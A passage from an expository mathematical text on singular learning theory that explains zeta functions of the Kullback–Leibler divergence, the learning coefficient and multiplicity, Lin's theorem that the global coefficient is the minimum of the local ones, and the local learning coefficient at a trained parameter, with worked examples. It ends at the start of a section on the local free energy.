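# Local Zeta Functions and the Local Learning Coefficient of a Trained Parameter

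## The Kullback–Leibler divergence, its zeta function and the learning coefficient

The learning coefficient measures how complex a statistical model is, relative to the distribution it has to describe. It belongs to singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics in which Sumio Watanabe applied algebraic geometry to models, such as neural networks, where many different parameters give the same probability distribution. Watanabe introduced the coefficient in 2001 and set out the full theory in a 2009 book, *Algebraic Geometry and Statistical Learning Theory*. His coefficient describes a model as a whole, with all its possible parameters. In *The Local Learning Coefficient*, Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023) defined a version for a single parameter, which can be applied to one trained network. This section starts with the global coefficient because the definition and theorems of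 the local one are based on it.

### Model, truth and prior

A model is a family of probability distributions p(x|w), one for each parameter w in a set W of d-dimensional space. For a neural network, w lists all the weights. The data X₁, …, X_n are independent draws from a distribution q(x), the truth. A prior φ(w) spreads probability over W before any data arrive. The Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth to the model is

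K(w) = ∫ q(x) log [q(x) / p(x|w)] dx.

It is never negative, and it equals zero exactly when p(x|w) and q(x) are the same distribution.

People who train networks look at the loss instead. The population loss L(w) = −∫ q(x) log p(x|w) dx is the average negative log-likelihood on fresh data. Splitting the logarithm in K gives L(w) = K(w) + S, where S = −∫ q(x) log q(x) dx is the entropy of the truth. Since S does not depend on w, the graphs of L and K have the same shape at different heights. (The appendix of Lau and colleagues has L = K − S. The sign should be plus, but the slip does no harm there, because the definitions use only differences of losses.)

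Suppose that the truth is realizable, meaning that some parameter reproduces q exactly; otherwise one subtracts the minimum of K and needs a further condition. The parameters with K(w) = 0 form the zero set. In the classical theory this set is a single point w₀, and K is bowl-shaped around it. *On Higher-Order Geometric Refinements of Classical Covariance Asymptotics* (Amir and Ghosh, 2026) gives the standard expansion K(w₀ + h) = ½ hᵀ I(w₀) h + o(‖h‖²), where I(w₀) is the Fisher information matrix, the covariance matrix of the derivatives of log p(x|w) with respect to w. If I(w₀) is invertible, K is quadratic to leading order in every direction. If it is not, the quadratic term vanishes in some directions, and the behavior of K there depends on the higher-order terms.

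Lau and colleagues call a model regular if different parameters always give different distributions and the Fisher information matrix is positive definite everywhere. Any other model is singular. Small examples show that a model can fail either condition.

The smallest two-layer linear network predicts y = abx from an input x, with weights a and b and standard normal noise. If the true slope is c and the inputs have mean square 1, the Kullback–Leibler divergence is K(a, b) = ½(ab − c)². For c = 1, its zero set is the hyperbola ab = 1, a smooth curve of equally good weights. For c = 0, the zero set consists of the two coordinate axes. The origin, where they cross, is a singularity of the zero set, meaning that no smooth change of coordinates turns the set near that point into a single curve.

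The second failure can occur in a model with only one parameter. Amir and Ghosh consider the normal distribution with mean t³ and variance 1. Different values of t give different distributions, yet the Fisher information is zero at t = 0, and if the truth is at t = 0, then K(t) = t⁶/2. If the truth is at t = 1 instead, K is approximately quadratic near its minimum. Watanabe's reviews accordingly apply the word "regular" to a pair of truth and model, and require only a unique minimizer with a positive definite Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives of L). By this definition, the cubic family is regular for the truth at 1 and singular for the truth at 0. The learning coefficient also differs between the two cases, so it depends on the truth as well as the architecture.

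### The zeta function

For a complex number z, the zeta function of the pair (K, φ) is

ζ(z) = ∫ K(w)^z φ(w) dw.

*Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework* (Watanabe, 2024) traces this integral to Gel'fand. When the real part of z is positive, K^z stays bounded on a compact W and the integral converges. When z is negative, K^z blows up on the zero set, and the integral is finite only if the blow-up is mild enough. The point at which the integral first diverges, as real z decreases from zero, depends on how much prior probability lies where K is nearly zero.

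In one dimension the whole calculation fits on a line. Let K(w) = w^(2k) on the interval [0,1], with a uniform prior. Then

ζ(z) = ∫₀¹ w^(2kz) dw = 1/(2kz + 1).

The integral converges only when the real part of z is above −1/(2k), but the right-hand side is defined for every complex z except −1/(2k), where it has a pole. The right-hand side is the unique analytic continuation of ζ beyond the region where the integral converges. *The Exact Asymptotic Form of Bayesian Generalization Error in Latent Dirichlet Allocation* (Hayashi, 2021) uses the case k = 1 to explain analytic continuation.

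The same happens in general if K is analytic (a convergent power series represents it near every point) and if W and φ are reasonably well behaved. The zeta function then extends to the whole complex plane, and its poles are negative rational numbers. If the largest pole is −λ and has order m, then λ is the learning coefficient and m is its multiplicity. For K = w^(2k), λ = 1/(2k) and m = 1, so λ is smaller when the minimum is flatter.

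One way to prove the continuation uses a differential equation, which Watanabe's 2024 review states as D K^(z+1) = b(z) K^z. Here D is a differential operator and b is a polynomial; the monic b of lowest degree is the Bernstein–Sato polynomial of K. For K = w², D can be a quarter of the second derivative, with b(z) = (z+1)(z+½), since differentiating w^(2z+2) twice gives (2z+2)(2z+1)w^(2z). Replacing K^z in the integral by D K^(z+1)/b(z), and moving the derivatives onto the prior by integration by parts, gives an integral that converges one unit further to the left. Repeating this step extends the function to the whole complex plane, and new poles can come only from the zeros of b.

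Two models with the same number of parameters can have different learning coefficients. For K = x² + y² with a uniform prior on the unit disc, polar coordinates give ζ(z) = 2∫₀¹ r^(2z) r dr = 1/(z + 1), so λ = 1. For K = x²y⁴ with a uniform prior on the unit square, the integral factors into ζ(z) = 1/((2z + 1)(4z + 1)). Its poles are −1/2 and −1/4, and the larger gives λ = 1/4.

Because −λ is the largest pole, any pole −μ gives the upper bound λ ≤ μ. *Stochastic complexity of Bayesian networks* (2012) uses this to bound λ from above for a class of models whose zero sets are too complicated for a full calculation.

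Some papers use the opposite sign convention. Lin (2010), in *Ideal-Theoretic Strategies for Asymptotic Approximation of Marginal Likelihood Integrals*, integrates K^(−z), so the poles are positive and λ is the smallest of them. For a sum of squares f₁² + … + f_r², Lin also introduces a factor of two by raising the sum to the power −z/2, which makes the smallest pole 2λ. *A note on the learning coefficient of exceptional singularities* (2026) uses the same exponent, so it takes half of the pole as the learning coefficient.

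### Volume near the zero set

Let V(ε) be the prior probability of the set where K(w) < ε. As ε shrinks, this set closes in on the zero set, and the speed at which its volume falls is again λ. For the examples so far, and for K = x²y², which is the linear network with true slope 0 up to a constant factor, one can work out V(ε) exactly:

| K | Parameter set | ζ(z) | V(ε) |
|---|---|---|---|
| w^(2k) | [0,1] | 1/(2kz + 1) | ε^(1/(2k)) |
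| x² + y² | unit disc | 1/(z + 1) | ε |
| x²y⁴ | unit square | 1/((2z + 1)(4z + 1)) | 2ε^(1/4) − ε^(1/2) |
| x²y² | unit square | 1/(2z + 1)² | ε^(1/2) (1 + ½ log(1/ε)) |

Each pole reappears as an exponent. The third row has two poles, and the term from the larger one dominates for small ε. In the last row the two poles coincide, and the resulting double pole produces a logarithm in the volume. At ε = 0.0001, the region where K < ε covers 0.01% of the disc for x² + y², but 19% of the square for x²y⁴.

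The correspondence holds in general because the zeta function is a transform of the volume. Let v(t) be the derivative of V(t), the density of the values that K takes when one draws w from the prior. Sorting the parameters by their value of K turns the integral over W into an integral over t:

ζ(z) = ∫ t^z v(t) dt.

This is a Mellin transform, and one can invert it. If v(t) behaves like t^(λ−1) (log 1/t)^(m−1) near zero, then integrating it against t^z produces a constant times 1/(z + λ)^m, which is a pole of order m at −λ. Going backwards, a largest pole of that kind forces that behaviour of v, and integrating v from 0 to ε gives

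V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

for some constant c > 0. Watanabe therefore describes λ as a generalized dimension. Lau and colleagues offer a reading in bits. To single out the region K < ε inside W takes −log₂ V(ε) bits, and when m = 1, halving an already small ε costs about λ bits more.

### Coordinates that turn K into a monomial

The examples were easy because K was a monomial, or became one in polar coordinates. For a realistic model K is neither. Hironaka proved in 1964 that suitable coordinates always exist, and Watanabe's theory uses his theorem, the resolution of singularities, as its main tool. In the form that Watanabe (2022), in *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics*, gives, there is an analytic map w = g(u) from a new space onto W, one-to-one away from the zero set, and finitely many coordinate charts on the new space, in each of which

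K(g(u)) = u₁^(2k₁) u₂^(2k₂) ··· u_d^(2k_d),

φ(g(u)) |g′(u)| = b(u) |u₁^(h₁) u₂^(h₂) ··· u_d^(h_d)|.

Here |g′(u)| is the Jacobian determinant, the factor by which the map stretches volume, the exponents k_j and h_j are non-negative integers, and b(u) is positive. Substituting w = g(u) in the zeta function leaves its value unchanged and makes it a sum of integrals over the charts. In each chart the variables separate, and the j-th variable with k_j > 0 contributes a factor with denominator 2k_j z + h_j + 1 and so a possible pole at −(h_j + 1)/(2k_j). (Hayashi leaves the +1 out of these denominators in one display, though his final formula has it.) The largest pole gives

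λ = min (h_j + 1)/(2k_j),

where the minimum runs over all charts and all variables with k_j > 0. The multiplicity m is the largest number of variables in one chart that attain the minimum. The map g is not unique, but every choice yields the same λ and m, since they come from the one function ζ.

The standard way to find g is to blow up a point, which means replacing it with the set of directions through it. For x² + y², the substitution x = u, y = uv, where v gives the direction, yields K = u²(1 + v²) and a Jacobian factor |u|. Because 1 + v² is positive, we can absorb it into u. With k = 1 and h = 1, the formula gives (1 + 1)/2 = 1, as before.

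Some functions need more than one blow-up. For K = x² + y⁴, the substitution x = uv, y = v gives K = v²(u² + v²) with Jacobian factor |v|, and u² + v² is still not a monomial. A second substitution, u = st, v = t, gives K = t⁴(1 + s²) with total Jacobian factor t², so the ratio is (2 + 1)/4 = 3/4. The remaining charts give ratios of 3/4 and 1, so the smallest ratio is λ = 3/4.

Watanabe's 2024 review lists shortcuts for computing the learning coefficient. If K is a sum of two functions that share no variables, and the prior factors in the same way, the coefficients add, so x² + y⁴ has coefficient 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4. If K is a product of two such functions, its coefficient is the smaller of the two, so x²y⁴ has coefficient 1/4. If the two factors have equal coefficients, as in x²y², their multiplicities add. Lin proves all three rules.

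The sum rule also gives the learning coefficient of a regular model. Near the single zero of K, its leading part is a positive definite quadratic form, which a linear change of coordinates turns into a sum of d squares. Each square contributes 1/2, so m = 1 and λ = d/2, half the number of parameters, whatever the truth. If instead the Hessian of K has determinant zero at some point of the zero set, and the prior is positive there, then λ < d/2. This is because along a direction where the second derivative of K vanishes, the third must vanish too, since K is never negative. K then grows no faster than a fourth power in that direction, which contributes at most 1/4 instead of 1/2. For example, the cubic family with truth at 0 has K = t⁶/2 and λ = 1/6, compared with λ = 1/2 when the truth is at 1.

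When the prior φ is positive on the zero set of K, λ depends only on the geometry of K, and algebraic geometers call it the real log canonical threshold, or threshold for short. A prior that vanishes at the singular points can raise λ. Jeffreys' prior, which is proportional to the square root of the determinant of the Fisher information matrix, vanishes there, and Watanabe's 2022 review notes that λ is then at least d/2 even in a singular model.

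### The free energy

So far λ has been a fact about the shape of K. It matters for learning because of the free energy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model and prior together assign to the data:

F_n = −log ∫ p(X₁|w) ··· p(X_n|w) φ(w) dw.

Statisticians use this number to compare models, and a lower value means the model accounts for the data better. Let L_n(w) be the empirical loss, the average of −log p(X_i|w) over the sample, and let w₀ be any point of the zero set. The product in the integral is exp(−nL_n(w)). Factoring out exp(−nL_n(w₀)) leaves an integral of exp(−nK_n(w)) φ(w), where K_n(w) = L_n(w) − L_n(w₀) is a sample average whose expected value is K(w).

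Replace K_n by K for a moment. The integral becomes a Laplace integral, and sorting parameters by their value of K works as it did for the zeta function:

∫ exp(−nK(w)) φ(w) dw = ∫ exp(−nt) v(t) dt.

For large n, only values of t of order 1/n matter. Substituting v(t) ≈ c t^(λ−1) (log 1/t)^(m−1) and s = nt gives n^(−λ) (log n)^(m−1) times an integral over s that tends to a constant. The negative logarithm of this product is λ log n − (m−1) log log n plus a constant.

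The real K_n fluctuates around K, and the fluctuations could in principle swamp a logarithm. Watanabe writes nK_n = nK − √(nK) ξ_n, where ξ_n is a normalized random error. In the region that matters nK is of order one, so the error term is of order one too, provided that ξ_n itself behaves. On the original parameter space it does not: at the zero set its formula reads 0/0. In the coordinates of the resolution the zeros in numerator and denominator cancel, and ξ_n converges to a Gaussian process, a random function with normally distributed values. A realizable truth is enough for this step. The result is Watanabe's formula

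F_n = nL_n(w₀) + λ log n − (m−1) log log n + O_p(1),

in which O_p(1) stands for a random remainder that stays bounded in probability as n grows.

With λ = d/2 and m = 1, the formula reduces to the Bayesian information criterion, whose penalty is (d/2) log n for a model with d parameters. This penalty is too large for a singular model. For the two-weight linear network with true slope 0 and a million samples, λ = 1/2 and m = 2, so the two logarithmic terms come to 6.9 − 2.6 = 4.3, while the criterion gives 13.8. With true slope 1, the zero set is the smooth hyperbola, m drops to 1, and the penalty is 6.9. Each case also has a bounded remainder, which at this sample size may not be small compared with the difference of 2.6 between the two penalties.

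The Bayesian average over all parameters assigns the next data point a negative log-probability of F_(n+1) − F_n, the increase in free energy. Its expected excess over the entropy S is therefore the expected growth of the penalty, which Hayashi gives as λ/n − (m−1)/(n log n) plus smaller terms. A predictor that averages over the whole posterior distribution thus learns faster when the learning coefficient λ is low. Neither formula bounds the error of a network that training has left at one particular w, because that network is a different predictor.

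## Why the global threshold is the smallest of the local ones

A zero set usually contains many parameters, and K can have a different shape near each of them. Take K(w) = w²(1 − w)⁴ on [0,1], which has zeros at 0 and 1. Near 0 it looks like w², and near 1 like (1 − w)⁴, so on their own the two zeros would give coefficients of 1/2 and 1/4. With a uniform prior, the zeta function is a beta integral:

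ζ(z) = ∫₀¹ w^(2z) (1 − w)^(4z) dw = Γ(2z + 1) Γ(4z + 1) / Γ(6z + 2).

The gamma function Γ has poles at 0, −1, −2 and so on. As z decreases from zero, the factor Γ(4z + 1) is the first to reach a pole, at z = −1/4. The global learning coefficient is therefore 1/4, the smaller of the two local values. For every zero set, including those with infinitely many points, the global coefficient is the smallest of the local ones.

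### The theorem

For a zero P of K, let λ(P) and m(P) be the coefficient and multiplicity that come from integrating K^z φ over a small neighbourhood of P in W. Suppose that W is compact and that finitely many analytic inequalities define it. Lin proves that

(λ, m) = min (λ(P), m(P)),

where the minimum runs over all zeros P of K in W.

The minimum is taken over pairs (λ, m), ordered so that the smaller λ comes first and, if the λ's are equal, the larger m comes first. This is the order of the penalties λ log n − (m − 1) log log n for large n. For K = x²y², the crossing point of the two axes has the pair (1/2, 2) and every other zero has (1/2, 1), so the global pair is (1/2, 2). The n required for the penalties to follow this order can be very large. If one ignores the bounded terms, a zero with the pair (0.5, 1) has a lower penalty than one with (0.6, 2) only when n exceeds about 3 × 10¹⁵.

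Some papers, including *Learning Coefficients in Semi-Regular Models* (Kurumadani, 2024) and *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026), define the global threshold as the minimum of the local ones. With that definition, the theorem connects the threshold to the pole of the zeta function, and so to the free energy.

### The proof

The proof starts with a single point P. If K(P) > 0, then K lies between two positive constants near P, so the integral of K^z over a small neighbourhood of P converges for every complex z and has no pole. Lin sets λ(P) = ∞ in this case, so λ never attains its minimum at P.

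If K(P) = 0, we can use the resolution map g, which turns K into a monomial in each chart. The points that g sends to P form a compact set, so finitely many charts centred on such points cover them. λ(P) is the smallest ratio (h_j + 1)/(2k_j) in these charts. Multiplying the prior by a smooth non-negative weight that is positive at P changes the constants in the integral but not the exponents, so λ(P) and m(P) stay the same. The size of the neighbourhood does not matter either, once it fits inside the charts, because each surface u_j = 0 that produces a pole passes through a point that g sends to P, and shrinking the neighbourhood does not remove it. León-Cardenal, Veys and Zúñiga-Galindo (2013), in *Poles of Archimedean Zeta Functions for Analytic Mappings*, state for such weights that −λ(P) is the largest pole and that its order is m(P).

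Now give every point of W a neighbourhood of this kind. Because W is compact, finitely many of them, around points P₁, …, P_N, already cover it. Choose a partition of unity for this cover. This is a set of smooth non-negative functions σ₁, …, σ_N that add up to 1 everywhere on W, with σ_i equal to zero outside the i-th neighbourhood and positive at P_i. Multiplying the integrand by σ₁ + … + σ_N splits the zeta function into a finite sum:

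ζ(z) = Σ_i ∫ K(w)^z φ(w) σ_i(w) dw.

Here σ_i is only a weight, so the i-th integral has its largest pole at −λ(P_i), with order m(P_i).

A sum of functions can lose a pole if their leading terms cancel. For example, (x² − 1)² has two zeros, at 1 and −1, each with coefficient 1/2. If we integrate its powers over [−2, 2] with the weight φ(x) = x, the left and right halves cancel and the zeta function is zero everywhere. This cannot happen with a prior, because a prior is never negative. When z is real and slightly above the pole, each integral is positive, so its leading term is c_i/(z + λ(P_i))^(m(P_i)) with c_i > 0. Positive terms cannot cancel, so the largest pole of the sum comes from the smallest λ(P_i), and its order is the largest multiplicity among the points that share this value.

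So far we have taken the minimum only over the N chosen points. For any other zero Q, we can add its neighbourhood to the cover and repeat the argument. The zeta function is unchanged, so the global pair is also the minimum over these N + 1 points, and the pair at Q cannot be below it. Since Q was arbitrary, the global pair is the minimum over all zeros, and at least one zero attains it.

### An example in which one point decides

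Let K(x, y) = x²(x² + y²)² on the unit disc, with a uniform prior. The zero set is the part of the line x = 0 inside the disc. Near a point (0, y₀) with y₀ ≠ 0, the factor (x² + y²)² is close to the constant y₀⁴, so K behaves like a multiple of x² and the local pair is (1/2, 1). At the origin this factor vanishes as well. In polar coordinates K = r⁶ cos²θ, and

ζ(z) = (1/π) · 1/(6z + 2) · ∫₀^(2π) |cos θ|^(2z) dθ.

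The radial factor has a pole at −1/3. The angular integral still converges there and diverges only when z reaches −1/2. The origin therefore has the pair (1/3, 1), and by the theorem the whole model has the same pair. With a million samples, the penalty λ log n is 4.6, compared with 6.9 for a model whose zeros all have λ = 1/2, like the other points of the line.

The volume of the region K < ε shows how a single point can have this effect. At height y, the region is a strip of width about 2√ε/y², as long as the strip is narrower than |y|, which requires |y| to be larger than about ε^(1/6). The area near any fixed point of the line other than the origin therefore shrinks like ε^(1/2), but the factor 1/y² grows closer to the origin. Integrating the width from y = ε^(1/6) to y = 1 gives an area of order ε^(1/2) · ε^(−1/6) = ε^(1/3).

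The posterior concentrates near the origin slowly as the number of samples n grows. If we ignore sampling noise, its density is proportional to exp(−nK). With a million samples, about 6% of the posterior still lies more than 0.5 away from the origin. This share falls like n^(−1/6), so halving it takes 64 times as much data.

### Small balls and nearby zeros

The theorem also applies to a ball around P in place of W. The zeta function of the ball then gives the smallest pair among the zeros inside it. Shrinking the ball can only remove zeros, so this minimum can only rise or stay the same. The proof showed that the minimum stops changing once the ball is small enough, and that its final value is the pair at P. Zeros sufficiently close to P therefore cannot have a smaller pair than P.

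In the example, a ball of radius 0.2 around (0, 0.1) contains the origin and gives 1/3. A ball of radius 0.05 or smaller around the same point gives 1/2. Every ball around the origin gives 1/3, even though all the other zeros in it have coefficient 1/2. To give the local coefficient at (0, y₀), where y₀ ≠ 0, a ball around that point must therefore have a radius less than |y₀|.

This property, called lower semicontinuity, means that along a sequence of zeros converging to P, λ can drop at the limit but cannot jump up. It also follows from the resolution. León-Cardenal and colleagues describe the threshold at P as the smallest ratio among the surfaces u_j = 0 whose image under g contains P. In the example, the substitution x = uv, y = u gives K = u⁶v²(1 + v²)² with Jacobian factor |u|. The surface u = 0 has ratio 2/6 = 1/3, and g sends all of it to the origin. The surface v = 0 has ratio 1/2,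 and its image is the line x = 0. The coefficient is therefore 1/3 at the origin and 1/2 elsewhere on the line. Over a compact W, finitely many such surfaces suffice, so λ(P) takes only finitely many values.

Semicontinuity holds as the parameter moves while the truth stays fixed. Algebraic geometers know more about the complex log canonical threshold, which they define with complex variables. *Variation of log canonical thresholds in linear systems* (2014) proves that the complex threshold is lower semicontinuous when the function varies within a family, and *IMPANGA lecture notes on log canonical thresholds* (2011) lists semicontinuity among its deeper properties. Lower semicontinuity can fail for the real threshold when the truth changes. Suppose the model is a normal distribution with variance 1 and mean a² + b² + c², and the true mean is t. Then K = ½(a² + b² + c² − t)². For t = 0, the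 only zero is the origin, K is half the fourth power of the distance from it, and λ = 3/4. For t > 0, the zero set is a sphere of radius √t, K is quadratic across the sphere, and λ = 1/2. An arbitrarily small change in the truth thus lowers the coefficient at parameters arbitrarily close to the origin. The complex threshold is 1/2 in both cases, because a² + b² + c² = 0 has many complex solutions besides the origin.

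### Upper bounds from a single zero

The theorem gives λ ≤ λ(P) for every zero P, so calculating λ(P) at just one convenient zero gives an upper bound on the global coefficient λ. Kurumadani points out that the exact value is much harder to get, because the derivatives of K can differ between zeros and one has to examine every zero.

For a convenient class of zeros, Kurumadani gives a formula. Let r be the rank of the Fisher information matrix at P, and suppose that the log-likelihood ratio starts with terms of degree s in the remaining d − r parameters. If these terms never vanish, except when all those parameters are zero, and are always linearly independent of the r first-order terms, then

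λ(P) = ½ (r + (d − r)/s).

Each parameter that acts at first order counts in full, and each of the others counts as 1/s of a parameter.

This formula requires P to be an isolated zero. Kurumadani (2024), in *Real Log Canonical Thresholds at Non-singular Points*, extends the method to many points at which the zero set is smooth, and most points of a zero set are of that kind. One example is a mixture of two coins. Someone picks a coin at random, tosses it twice and records the number of heads. The first coin has probability ½ + a of heads, the second has ½ + b, and the chance of picking the second is ½ + τ. If the true distribution comes from a fair coin, a = b = 0 reproduces it for every τ, so the zero set contains a line. Two directions lead away from this line, so a general theorem of Watanabe's gives λ ≤ 2/2 = 1. Kurumadani expands K near τ = 0 and finds that, after a change of coordinates,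 it is quadratic in one of these directions and quartic in the other. The local coefficient is therefore 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4, half the value of 3/2 for a regular model with three parameters.

In this case we can check the remaining zeros too. If the model never picks the first coin, that coin's bias a can take any value, and the model matches the truth whenever b = 0. By Lin's comparison rule, two non-negative functions have the same local pair if each is at most a constant times the other near P. Let v = ½ − τ be the chance of picking the first coin. Near the truth, K is comparable to M₁² + M₂², where M₁ = va + (1 − v)b and M₂ = va² + (1 − v)b² are the averages of the bias and of its square. If we use M₁ as a coordinate in place of b, then M₂ equals va²/(1 − v) plus a multiple of M₁, so K is comparable to M₁² + v²a⁴. For v = 0 and a ≠ 0, this is quadratic in M₁ and in v, so the local coefficient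 is 1. For v = 0 and a = 0, the sum and product rules give 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4. The same holds by symmetry if the model never picks the second coin. The smallest local value is therefore 3/4, so the upper bound from one zero is exact for this model.

An upper bound computed at a badly chosen zero can be far too high. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) reports large gaps between an earlier bound for these networks and the known coefficients. It therefore derives bounds at singular points of the zero set. For networks with a single input unit, its bound matches the known local value.

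Another bound needs only the exponents in the Taylor series of K at P. Each monomial's exponents give a point in d-dimensional space. The Newton polyhedron consists of the convex hull of these points and every point reachable from it by increasing coordinates. If the diagonal enters the polyhedron at (s, …, s), then λ(P) ≤ 1/s for an interior point P. For x²(x² + y²)², the exponents are (6, 0), (4, 2) and (2, 4), the diagonal enters at (3, 3), and the bound of 1/3 is exact. In *Programs as Singularities*, Murfet and Troiani (2026) apply this bound to Turing machines embedded in a continuous space of "noisy" programs. If a machine corrects its own errors, many low-order terms of the Taylor series vanish. The diagonal then enters the polyhedron further out, which lowers the upper bound on the machine's local coefficient.

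### Zeros on the boundary

When a zero lies on the edge of W, only part of its surroundings belongs to the model, and the shape of that part affects the coefficient. Lin shows this with two wedges at the origin. Take K = x²y⁴, first on the wedge 0 ≤ x ≤ y ≤ 1 and then on 0 ≤ y ≤ x ≤ 1. Up to constant factors, the zeta functions are

ζ₁(z) = 1/((2z + 1)(6z + 2)) and ζ₂(z) = 1/((4z + 1)(6z + 2)),

so the coefficients are 1/3 and 1/4. (Lin uses the function xy², for which the values are twice as large.) The function K is flattest near the axis y = 0, where it grows only like the fourth power of the distance. The wedge 0 ≤ y ≤ x contains a piece of this axis, and so has the same coefficient, 1/4, as a full neighbourhood of the origin. The other wedge touches the axis only at the origin, and its coefficient is higher.

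A boundary cannot lower the value of λ at a zero. Cutting away part of a neighbourhood removes a positive contribution from the integral, so the integral cannot diverge any earlier. But a boundary can raise λ without limit. For K = x² on the region 0 ≤ y ≤ x^N, 0 ≤ x ≤ 1, the zeta function is a multiple of 1/(2z + N + 1), so λ = (N + 1)/2. For N ≥ 2 this exceeds d/2 = 1, which is an upper limit for interior zeros when the prior is positive. Because a boundary cannot lower λ, zeros on the surface of one of the shrinking balls cannot reduce the ball's coefficient below that of its centre.

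Boundary zeros are common. In the model of Murfet and Troiani, the parameters are probabilities for the entries of a machine's code. For an ordinary Turing machine these probabilities are all zero or one, so it sits at a corner of the parameter space, and every zero of K lies on the boundary. In polynomial networks, whose activation function is a power, one can enlarge the weights into a unit and shrink the weights out of it without changing the network's function. *A note on the learning coefficient of exceptional singularities* observes that the zero set of such a network therefore extends to infinity and crosses the boundary of any compact W. Boundary zeros do not affect the minimum if all zeros would have the same pair in a full neighbourhood and at least one of them is interior, because the interior zero attains that pair and the boundary zeros cannot fall below it. If the zeros with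 low coefficients all lie on the boundary, the minimum depends on the shape of W, which is usually an arbitrary choice.

### Priors that vanish on the zero set

Lin's theorem allows the prior to contain an analytic factor that vanishes somewhere, but the local calculation must then include that factor. Suppose the prior in the disc example is proportional to x² + y², which is zero at the origin. The radial factor becomes 1/(6z + 4), with a pole at −2/3, so the largest pole is now the angular integral's pole at −1/2. The local coefficient at the origin rises from 1/3 to 1/2, the same as at the other zeros, and the global coefficient also rises to 1/2.

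The factor has to be analytic. For example, a prior proportional to exp(−1/x²) is smooth but vanishes at zero faster than any power of x. With K = x², the integral of x^(2z) exp(−1/x²) near zero therefore converges for every z, and the zeta function has no pole. The free energy then lacks the usual logarithmic penalty. If we replace the empirical loss by its average, the remaining integral of exp(−nx² − 1/x²) is of order exp(−2√n)/√n, so the penalty grows like 2√n.

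### Finding the minimizing point

By the theorem, some zero attains the minimum, but the proof does not locate it. A random search of the zero set will usually miss it. In the disc example, the minimum is at the origin, but a point drawn uniformly from the line x = 0 has coefficient 1/2 with probability one. The shape of the zero set does not help either, because nothing about a straight line distinguishes the origin from its other points, so one has to look at how K grows away from the line.

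The order of K at P, which is the lowest degree of any monomial in its Taylor series there, bounds λ(P) on both sides. If the order is k, then near P, K is at most a constant times the k-th power of the distance to P, and polar coordinates give λ(P) ≤ d/k for an interior point where the prior is positive. The *IMPANGA lecture notes on log canonical thresholds* give a lower bound of 1/k for the complex threshold. The real threshold is never below the complex one, so 1/k ≤ λ(P) ≤ d/k. This range is wide when there are many parameters, and a zero of higher order can have a larger coefficient than one of lower order.

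Lin conjectured that the sets on which the local pair is constant, and those on which the order is constant, each divide W into well-behaved pieces. With a positive prior, each piece with a constant pair should lie inside a piece with a constant order. This does not imply that the minimum always occurs at a point of highest order, although Lin took it to. Let K = x²((x − 1)⁴ + y⁴ + z⁴) on a large ball in three dimensions. At (1, 0, 0) the order is 4, and the coefficient is 3/4 by the sum rule. On the plane x = 0 the order is 2, and the coefficient is 1/2. The minimum therefore lies at the zeros of lower order, even though the pieces fit together as Lin conjectured.

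The search is easy when K is homogeneous, meaning that K(tw) = t^k K(w) for some fixed k. If P is a zero, then so is tP for every t > 0, and both points have the same local pair, because scaling by t maps a neighbourhood of P to a neighbourhood of tP and only multiplies K by a constant. As t goes to zero, tP approaches the origin, so by semicontinuity the pair at the origin is no larger than the pair at P. The origin therefore attains the minimum if it lies inside W and the prior is positive there. *Singular Learning Theory for Factor Analysis* (2025) cites Aoyagi for a version of this fact and uses it to confine its calculation to the origin.

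Other symmetries also shorten the search. If the prior is positive and an invertible analytic map leaves K unchanged and carries one interior zero to another, the two zeros have the same pair. For the two-weight linear network with true slope 1, the maps (a, b) → (ta, b/t), with t positive or negative, connect all the zeros, so one calculation is enough. In *A note on the learning coefficient of exceptional singularities*, the symmetries of one polynomial network divide all the parameters for a particular singular function into three families. One calculation for each family then gives the global coefficient, which is 4.

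## Defining a local coefficient by restricting the prior to a neighbourhood

The local coefficients considered so far are finite only where K is zero. A trained network almost never reproduces the truth exactly, so these coefficients do not apply to it. Lau, Murfet and Wei (2023) extended the definition to local minima of the population loss, including those where K is positive, in *Quantifying Degeneracy in Singular Models via the Learning Coefficient*, the first version of *The Local Learning Coefficient*. They credit the idea to a sketch in section 7.6 of Watanabe's 2009 book. Usage still varies. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks*, for example, defines a "local learning coefficient" only at parameters that reproduce the truth.

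### The construction

Let w* be a local minimum of L. Then some closed ball B centred on w* contains no point with a lower loss, so L(w) ≥ L(w*) on all of B. Let V_B = ∫_B φ(w) dw be the prior probability of the ball, and suppose that φ(w*) > 0. The function φ_B = φ/V_B is then a probability density on B. The model, the truth and φ_B form a learning problem of their own, with B as the parameter space. Its zeta function is

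ζ(z, w*) = ∫_B (K(w) − K(w*))^z φ_B(w) dw.

If the largest pole is −λ(w*) and has order m(w*), then λ(w*) is the local learning coefficient and m(w*) is the local multiplicity. Subtracting K(w*) makes the minimum on the ball zero, which produces a pole. The condition on the ball keeps K(w) − K(w*) from being negative, because complex powers of negative numbers are not well behaved.

For example, let

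K(w) = 8/15 + w⁴/2 − 3w⁵/5 + w⁶/6.

This function has its global minimum at w = 2, where K = 0 and K is quadratic to leading order. It has a second minimum at w = 0, where K = 8/15. Near 0, K(w) − K(0) behaves like w⁴/2, so the local coefficient there is 1/4. The ball around 0 can have any radius up to about 1.31, beyond which K drops below 8/15. The model's global learning coefficient is 1/2, which comes from the minimum at w = 2. A local minimum with excess loss can therefore have a lower coefficient than the whole model. The theorem that the global coefficient is the smallest local one applies only to the zeros of K.

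The general theory applies to the ball without change. As Lau and colleagues note, finitely many analytic inequalities define B, so the zeta function extends to the complex plane and λ(w*) is a positive rational number. The relation between poles and volumes also carries over. The prior probability V(ε) of the points in B with L(w) − L(w*) < ε satisfies

V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ(w*) (log 1/ε)^(m(w*)−1),

and Lau and colleagues use this as the definition in their main text. Because L and K differ by a constant, the loss alone is enough, and nobody needs to know the entropy of the truth. Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025), in *Almost Bayesian*, express the exponent as the limit of log(V(aε)/V(ε))/log a for a fixed a between 0 and 1, in which both the constant c and the logarithmic factor cancel. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) describes the local coefficient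 as the ordinary one for a model whose parameter space is the ball and whose prior is φ_B.

### The local free energy

The local free energy is the free energy with the integral restricted to B:

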